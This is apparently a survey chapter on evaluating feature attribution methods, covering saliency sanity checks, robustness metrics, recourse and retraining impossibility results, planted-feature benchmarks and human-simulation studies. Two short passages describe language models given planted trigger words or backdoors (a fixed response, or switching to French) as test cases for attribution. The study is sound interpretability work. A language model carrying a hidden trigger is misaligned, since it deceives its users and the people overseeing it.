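A pass-or-fail check needs a threshold. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomise one layer at a time and count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, a value they chose because people in an earlier study rated the quality of images above it as excellent. For a whole dataset, they average 1 − SSIM over all layers and images, and a method passes if the average is at least 0.01. This is lenient, because in a network of ten layers, a method would pass if its maps had an SSIM of 0.90 for one layer and did not change for the other nine.

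Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the measurement. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and randomises the network from the input end upwards. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse after the averaging removed some of the noise. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another, so this noise explains only a small part of the differences.

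Their efficient version compares only the original network with a fully random one:

score = (ξ(random network's map) − ξ(original map)) / ξ(original map)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative map with higher entropy, so a larger rise in entropy is better. Random scores have about the same entropy for the trained and the random network, so they get about 0, although they would have scored well under SSIM.

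With this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores. Hedström and colleagues also tested whether each check's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The efficient version improved modestly on the original check, scoring between 0.55 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 to 0.69.

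All ten tested methods changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all pass the minimal requirement. That requirement is reasonable for any use that involves the model, and it would exclude an edge detector, but it leaves a developer with nearly as many methods to choose from.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

Two loan applicants with almost identical finances would expect similar explanations. Researchers have also altered images so slightly that the prediction stayed the same while the saliency map changed completely. Robustness metrics measure how much this can happen. If φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, two common ones are:

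maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x̃ − x‖

Both take the maximum over inputs x̃ within a small distance r of x, and the bars denote the size of a difference, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lower values are better. The Lipschitz estimate divides by the distance between the inputs, so the same change in scores counts for more when the inputs are closer together.

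A low maximum sensitivity or Lipschitz estimate may be undesirable. A method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly robust but useless. In the savings example, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so at x = 0.99 with r = 0.02 it has a maximum sensitivity of 1 and a Lipschitz estimate of about 100. Yet its scores are correct on both sides, because saving a little more helps an applicant at 0.99 and doesn't help one at 1.01. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a Lipschitz estimate of only about 0.8, but it gives these applicants scores of 0.51 and 0.49, which misstate the effect of a small change for both.

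*Rethinking Robustness* proposes a measure to separate a method's instability from the model's. It compares x only with nearby inputs to which the network gives almost the same score for the predicted class:

OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖ over nearby x̃ with |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ

where F is that class score before its conversion to a probability. Adding random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. *Rethinking Robustness* instead trains a second network for each image to generate suitable variations.

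The experiments used three image datasets, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one, whereas OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful, which fits the savings example.

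A consistent ranking is weak evidence that OSR measures the right thing. The formula doesn't adjust for the scale of the scores, so a method that produces larger numbers could rank lower on every network for that reason alone. A network can also produce the same output from different features. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the output depends on x₁ at the first point and on x₂ at the second. The gradient correctly moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂, and OSR would penalise it for this change.

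### Robustness can rule out recourse

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some models. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that would give the user what she wants, whenever such a change is within her reach. Only the direction of the scores matters. They take robustness to mean continuity, which requires only that the scores never jump. A method with a finite local Lipschitz estimate at every input is continuous, so the theorem covers such methods too.

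One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let d be the average brightness of the person minus that of the background, and let the model's output be d². Suppose a user needs to raise the output by at least 1 and can change d by at most 2. If d is below −0.75, only lowering d works. If d is above 0.75, only raising d works. Between those values, either works.

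A recourse-sensitive score for d must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where the user could succeed by going either way. A score of zero gives her no direction, so no score can be both continuous and recourse sensitive here. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives 2d, which is continuous but equals zero when the person and the background are equally bright.

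The general theorem covers almost any definition of what the user wants, provided that it depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For each such definition, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. For some models, a method can have both. With a linear classifier, it can point to the nearest accepted input, and this direction changes smoothly from one user to the next. The same holds whenever the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. Fokkema and colleagues expect conflicts in most more complicated models, because some users will need to raise a feature that others need to lower.

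They also tried several methods on actual profile pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods, LIME and SHAP all gave flat maps. Following these maps would have changed every pixel equally or not at all, leaving the contrast unchanged.

Fokkema and colleagues put recourse ahead of robustness when recourse is the purpose. They suggest that an explanation could list every direction of change that works, such as making the background lighter or darker, but a single list of scores can't express that choice. A developer who rejects all non-robust methods in advance may therefore reject the ones that a user seeking recourse needs.

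### Correlated features and retraining

Scores can also change when the input stays the same and a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values across many predictions. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. They define three properties:

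- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that retraining might produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features j and k, retraining can produce a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also places j higher for f′. But k is more important in f′, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. If the ranking places k higher instead, it is not faithful to f. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

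Since the proof is short, the theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds. If two features are interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher half the time. Caraker and colleagues describe how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. The first tree uses one of the two features, perhaps by chance, and that feature absorbs most of the information they share. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula predicts that the model will use the chosen feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In trained models the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the effect was real but much weaker than predicted.

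They also surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, changing only the random seed. They then looked at every pair of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%) disagreed with the more common order of the two features.

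| Datasets | Number | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 features | 34 | 35% |
| 20 or more features | 43 | 93% |
| All | 77 | 68% |

The paper's introduction describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey supports a weaker claim, because it counted a dataset as unstable even if only one pair of unimportant features changed order. Datasets with many features also have many pairs, so they are more likely to be counted as unstable by chance. If the true rate of disagreement for a pair were 5%, at least 3 of 20 models would still disagree about 8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, but they give the survey's statistical power as 60% in one place and 32% in another, and chance disagreements would make the estimate too high. The survey does show that retraining often reorders some correlated features,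 but not how often this would change a user's conclusions.

They address this by giving up completeness. They train several models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from noise. For M models, they divide the average difference by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M) and treat the order as unreliable if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. They report that using 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%.

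Suppose half the models give income an importance of 3 and debt an importance of 1, while the other half do the reverse. Both features average 2, so the method reports a tie, although no single model relies on them equally. Caraker and colleagues accept this because they want to explain what this kind of model generally learns from the data. That suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. But a lender has to explain a refusal by the one model it used, and if that model relied mainly on debt, a lender who reported the tie would give the applicant the wrong reason.

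## The case for testing on models whose reasoning is known

A lender usually doesn't know which features its model uses, so it can't check an explanation directly. Removal tests and axioms offer only indirect evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) proposes building cases where researchers do know which features the model uses. LIME and SHAP define importance differently, but an explanation from either is wrong if it highlights a feature that the model ignores. That mistake would mislead an auditor as much as a loan applicant, so a developer can reject a method that makes it without knowing who the users will be.

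The hard part is making sure that the model uses the planted feature. An early test used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and its designers assumed that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it was accurate when given either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could also have been correct.

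### Making the other features useless

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking the link between the original image and its label. They start with photographs of two similar bird species. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label, so at r = 0.5 the birds carry no information about the labels. They then alter part of every image that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. A network that reaches 95% must therefore be using the alteration.

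The correct region has to include places where an alteration could have been. Suppose a watermark at the top marks one class and a watermark at the bottom marks the other. A network could look only at the top and treat an empty top edge as the sign of the second class. The test therefore counts both edges as correct in every image. A method's score is the share of its attribution that falls in the correct region R:

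share = Σᵢ∈R |aᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|

At r = 0.5, the share of attribution in the correct region should be close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69%, but the correct region covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have averaged 40%. SHAP's results also depended strongly on the kind of alteration, so success with a watermark doesn't show that it would reveal reliance on a slight change of colour.

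The expected score of 100% is somewhat too strict. High accuracy shows that the network's decisions depend on the alteration, but the bird's plumage could still move the output from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing the decision, and a faithful method would attribute some of the output to it. Thousands of tiny scores outside the region can also add up to a large share of the total. Neither objection obviously explains why the share inside the region rose consistently during training only for SHAP with watermarks. It should have risen in the other cases too, as the networks came to rely on the alteration.

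Zhou and colleagues also varied r. At r = 0.7, a network using only the original image can be at most 70% accurate. For a perfect network, the alteration raises accuracy by 50 percentage points if it becomes available first and by at least 30 if it becomes available last. The average is at least 40 of the total 50-point gain, so by the Shapley value the alteration should get at least 80% of the credit. The share SHAP assigned to the alteration followed this pattern for watermarks but not for other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the results at r = 0.5, because the bound applies to accuracy over a whole dataset, while the maps explain single outputs.

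### Measuring the overlap

Some tests compare a set of selected features F, such as the highest-scoring pixels, with the set C that the model uses:

precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

intersection over union = |F ∩ C| / |F ∪ C|

If the model uses 100 pixels and a map's top 100 pixels include 60 of them, precision and recall are both 0.6, and intersection over union is 60/140, or about 0.43. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, note that intersection over union loses information about scores on irrelevant objects because it keeps only the top pixels, so they also report the share of attribution on each object.

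Signed scores allow finer distinctions. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) arranges four photographs in a square, two from the class to be explained. Positive scores on those two count as true positives, positive scores on the others as false positives, and negative scores on the others as true negatives. This scoring is approximate because it assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs with that label. If the square contains two breeds of dog, one dog may raise the network's score for the other breed, and a map that highlighted both would be faithful.

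In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) remove the doubt by cutting connections inside the network. Each photograph in the square gets its own classifier, which receives nothing from the other three, so any credit outside that photograph must be an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight every instance of a class. Grad-CAM did this because it weights its feature maps the same way at every position. RISE also did poorly because its random masks give credit to irrelevant pixels that happen to be visible alongside relevant ones.

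Gradient methods were almost perfect, but this test is easy for them because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. When an ordinary network was given the whole square, their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. But that network had no cut connections, so it might have used some of the pixels outside the photograph, and some of those scores might have been correct. The design also can't show whether a method highlights the right part of the right photograph.

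Rao and colleagues found two reasons why the usual comparison of gradient methods with Grad-CAM is misleading. First, Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, while gradient methods explain all of it. When they applied Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input to the same late layer, both located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Second, blurring the Integrated Gradients map of the full image improved its results, and on one network it then did better than Grad-CAM. Gains from blurring on removal tests could come from the shape of the removed area, but this gain can't, so it supports the view that blurring can make a map more accurate.

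### Planted words

Text allows similar tests. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network reached 97% accuracy, so it must have been using the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. Researchers sometimes read such weights as attributions, but the articles got 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

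In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined it. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger, so the networks still had to learn from ordinary text.

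They checked that the networks used the planted words by testing them on new texts that all contained a shortcut. Networks trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while those trained only on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. The table shows precision on short film reviews for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and for BERT, a language model from 2018. The number of selected words equals the number of planted words.

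| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: two words | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: two words | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half the planted words when the shortcut involved two of them. Gradient × Input had the opposite pattern. Every method did well on one-word shortcuts on the LSTM, so a developer who had tested only those would have had no reason to expect these differences.

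Small choices in computing the scores mattered as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives a list of slopes for each word, which the researcher must combine into one score. The results above treat the list as a vector and use its length. When Bastings and colleagues instead took the average slope, which lets positive and negative slopes cancel, the gradient's precision on BERT fell from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45 on these reviews. That difference is large, but small differences between methods may not be reliable because each network was trained only once.

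### When the reasoning becomes more complex

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, SMERF, to vary how many features a network combines. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple labeling rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under one complex rule, both boxes must be present. Under another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't.

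They trained a network on the combinations of objects that the rule covers and checked that it was nearly perfect on new images of each combination. They could also confirm which objects changed the prediction by producing images that differed in only one object. These checks guard against hidden shortcuts better than overall accuracy, which can stay high even if a network gets a rare combination wrong.

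A method passed on a combination if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to the image lowered every method's score, even though the network's reasoning stayed the same.

Every method's average score fell under the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP narrowly reached the threshold, while Grad-CAM fell further. Only a version of LRP passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for one complex rule. In the published examples, Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told the rules apart. Scores fell again when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every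 method then scored far below the threshold on the worst combination, even under the simple rules.

Part of the fall may come from the answer key, because when features interact, it is less clear which ones deserve credit. In one rule, the letter matters only if the small box is absent. For an image with a small box and the letter B but no large box, the label is 0, and any credit to the letter counts as an error in SMERF. Suppose the network outputs ½ for an empty image, 1 for the letter alone, and 0 whenever the small box is there without the large one. The Shapley value is then −¾ for the box and ¼ for the letter, because the letter raises the output when it is added before the box. Even an exact Shapley calculation would thus put a quarter of its credit on an object that SMERF's answer key marks as irrelevant. It would still pass, so this ambiguity probably explains only some of the failures.

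In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further and set the network's weights by hand, so they know its whole mechanism. The table shows the average squared error of each method's scores on five such networks. Under "conflict", one feature cancels the effect of another. Under "interaction", one feature determines how much weight another gets. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate SHAP.

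| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLift | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

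All six methods are perfect on a weighted sum, but no single method is best on everything else. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them comes from how they estimate importance, not how they define it. The perfect scores of Integrated Gradients deserve some caution because Lee and colleagues derived the correct answers by setting features to a reference value, usually 0, which may favour methods that make a similar comparison.

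A hand-built network may also be unlike any that training would produce. In the conflict test, the cancellation makes the gradient zero, so gradient methods give no credit to either feature. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data, Integrated Gradients' error fell to 0.060, close to Shapley sampling's 0.068. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons. But a trained network follows the intended rule only approximately, so the correct attributions are less certain.

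Even so, simple networks are useful for exposing faulty software. Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, includes an implementation of DeepLift. On a network where some features couldn't affect the output, this implementation gave those features so much credit that its average error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a misplaced normalisation step, and correcting it brought the error to 0.

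*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a compromise between hand-built networks and real photographs. It uses 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Some training images lack parts, and for these the network learns to accept every species that matches the remaining parts. Removing a beak therefore doesn't create an out-of-distribution input. To test an attribution method, the researchers remove one part at a time and compare the fall in the network's output with the method's score for that part.

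Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of methods and networks. Among the methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average, but the order of methods such as RISE and Gradient × Input changed from one network to another. All the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. The weaker ranking results may be partly due to the answer key, which is based on the assumption that each part contributes separately and so undervalues parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for the real network, and they doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods.

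Researchers can also use planted answers to check removal tests. Domeniconi and colleagues placed coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class so that only the shape was informative. They measured how well each automatic metric correlated with the overlap between a map and the shape, and repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answers on both datasets, while ROAD did better.

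### Language models

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the trigger:

| Method | Reliable trigger | Less reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
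| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions of the model, but Occlusion's perfect score is almost guaranteed. If the trigger alone determines the response, removing any other word changes nothing, so Occlusion can give credit only to the trigger. The low scores in the last column are hard to interpret, because a model that responds less reliably may also be using other words. Integrated Gradients came last, although it was among the best on hand-built networks and imaginary birds. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the straight line it follows from a blank to a word passes through points that correspond to no word.

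Attribution can also mislead when researchers apply it to features inside a language model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them answer in French instead of English. Some features in the late layers get high attribution because they help produce the French text, even though changing them does not control the backdoor.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests a more demanding kind of reasoning, in which the model has to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. Another example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give this decisive example one of the two highest scores, since the model needs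 it and at least one other example to infer the rule.

The tests covered six models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Erasing one example at a time generally worked best, and the plain gradient usually did better than Integrated Gradients. On larger models, gradient methods tended to do worse, but asking the model to name the most informative example worked better, at least on some tasks. On three of the six tasks, which involved simple properties of sentences, no method did well.

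The models had also learned habits that made the answer key unreliable. In one task, the rule was to pick either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the others. Without the example labeled decisive, the smallest model was right 98% of the time when the rule concerned position and 0.5% when it concerned the different letter. It evidently assumed the position rule by default. Ye and colleagues used each rule for half the questions, so the model didn't need that example for about half of them. Erasure ranked the example first 56% of the time, which may be close to the best that a faithful method could do.

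## The case for measuring what people can do with an explanation

An attribution method can find a planted feature and still leave people unable to predict what the model will do next. Some researchers therefore test whether an explanation helps people understand the model. They argue that explanations exist for people, so a developer who can't foresee the final use should at least check for this understanding. Researchers usually test it by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reason that someone who can do this probably understands why the model behaves as it does.

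In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, she might learn that a model refused a loan mainly because of the applicant's debt, then predict whether it would approve the loan if the debt were halved.

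### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation is trivial with many methods, because people see an explanation of the output they have to predict. A LIME explanation, for instance, can include the probability the model assigned to each class, so people only have to copy the answer.

Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent this. In their forward test, people study explanations for some inputs and then predict the model's output on others. In their counterfactual test, people see an explanation for the original input and predict the model's output on an altered version. They also measure accuracy before people see any explanations, because people learn something from examples alone.

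Another risk is that people ignore the model and answer the question themselves. One model in the study judged film reviews correctly 81% of the time, so anyone who could tell a positive review from a negative one could have predicted its output about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time. They also required an answer to every question, because people might otherwise answer only the questions that an explanation covered, which would favour methods with narrow explanations.

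### Five methods on text and tables

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 answers. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, the student predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs, first without explanations and then with them.

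LIME was the only standard attribution method. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. Prototype is a separate model that classifies an input by its similarity to a stored example, and shows that example along with importance scores. Composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for text and tabular data cover the same answers as the columns for the two tests, grouped by data type instead of by test.

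| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold, LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain. If no method helped, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because no group repeated the test without explanations. But the study could easily have missed a useful gain of 5 points, because most of the confidence intervals extended about 9 points or more in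 each direction.

One sentence shows how LIME can help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave most of the credit to "funny" and "moment". Participants predicted the model's rating of an altered sentence that kept those words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". Three of six answers correctly predicted that the rating would stay positive before participants saw explanations from LIME or Prototype, and five of six did afterward.

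In another review, LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, so a reader would have expected the rating to stay the same, but it became negative. LIME did better on tables, possibly because a column such as age means the same thing in every record, while a word's effect depends on the sentence around it.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. On tables, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1 to LIME's 5.4, but it barely improved students' predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. A modest relationship remains possible, since on text a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

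### Replacing the person with a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replace the person with a second model, the student, which learns to imitate the model under study, the teacher. One student trains on texts and the teacher's outputs. Another also receives the 10% of words in each text that an attribution method scored highest. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new texts without any highlighted words. The method's score is

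gain = (agreement with the teacher after training with explanations) − (agreement after training without them)

Withholding explanations during the test prevents them from giving away the answer. Otherwise, a useless method could highlight the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. A student could then tell the answer from the position of the highlights without learning anything about the teacher.

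The teacher was a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues trained some students to attend to the words the method highlighted and others to predict those words. The table shows agreement with the teacher for one student of each kind. The student trained to predict the highlighted words is an LSTM with no attention mechanism.

| Highlighted words | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
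|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Useless code | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Gradient | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Gradient × Input | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Across all their students, Pruthi and colleagues found attention weights most useful, followed by Integrated Gradients. They also report that the useless code brings no benefit. For the LSTM student, however, the code raised agreement by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME did, although the gain from the code was not statistically significant. Random words alone raised this student's agreement by 4.7 points, so much of the apparent benefit of attribution did not depend on which words were chosen. Rankings from different students and training procedures had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

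A student model can learn from thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16, so the student test can measure smaller differences between methods. But a method may score well because its explanations give the student information about the task instead of the teacher. The teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so highlighting words that express an opinion can help a student even if the teacher relied on something else. This may be why attention ranked first here, although in Zhou and colleagues' test it gave hardly any extra weight to the planted articles that their network was using. Hase and Bansal's balanced inputs guard against this problem, but Pruthi and colleagues balanced the inputs only when they tested people.

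In that test, 30 crowd workers read 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without them. Accuracy was 75% for workers who had seen random words, 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, with no significant differences. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) takes the contrast with the automated results as a sign that student models don't reproduce what happens with people. The human results don't support the automated ranking, but with so few workers they are too imprecise to overturn it.

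A current language model can act as the reader without further training. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, then asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the passage. They did this for 1,204 pairs of questions and three small models from 2024. Showing GPT-5-mini the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Showing it the highest-ranked word changed the share by about 1 point at most. When another language model rewrote the attribution results as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. The same attribution method could therefore score very differently depending on how its results were presented.

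They also tested how much of the gain is specific to the model that wrote the explanation. One model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information that would help predict any of these models. This experiment used written reasoning, but attributions could help similarly by pointing to the relevant part of the passage.

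### What the user studies in method papers measure

Developers of new attribution methods often ask people which explanation they find helpful, which is an easier task than using one to make predictions. For *CafGa*, a tool that lets users choose which groups of words get scores, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked four experts to pick the most helpful of three explanations. The experts chose the user-customised explanations in 64% of comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether those explanations helped the experts predict anything.

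*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), which assigns Shapley values to shapes instead of pixels, reports a "forward simulation" with 43 participants. Each participant saw only the part of a photograph that a method ranked highest and answered the question "What is this object?" This measures whether people can recognise the object from that part. If a classifier identified ships by the water around them, a faithful method would show the water, and participants would fail to name the ship.

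The participants also chose the clearest and most accurate heatmap for each photograph. They named the object correctly most often with Grad-CAM (91.7%, compared with 89.7% for MorphoSHAP), but they preferred Grad-CAM's heatmap in only 15.2% of trials and MorphoSHAP's in 60.1%. The instruction to avoid heatmaps that were too broad may have contributed to this gap, because Grad-CAM's are typically blurry.

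Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, ran a larger study, with 200 participants. They studied models that match images to text, where a heatmap shows which part of the image fits a word such as "dog". Their method removes whatever the word's internal representation shares with those of related words. Participants looked at a heatmap and said which of two objects in the picture, if either, the model was focusing on. They rated their confidence and, after learning the correct answer, how well the heatmap helped them understand it, which the paper calls trust. The method improved accuracy, confidence and trust.

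The correct answer in this study was the word that the researchers had entered, so participants were guessing the query, not the model's behaviour. If the model confuses sheep with dogs, a faithful heatmap for "sheep" may highlight a dog, and that would lower the heatmap's score. The new method also had an advantage. The researchers gave it the names of both objects in the picture and one absent object, so it could remove the overlap between the options that participants had to tell apart.

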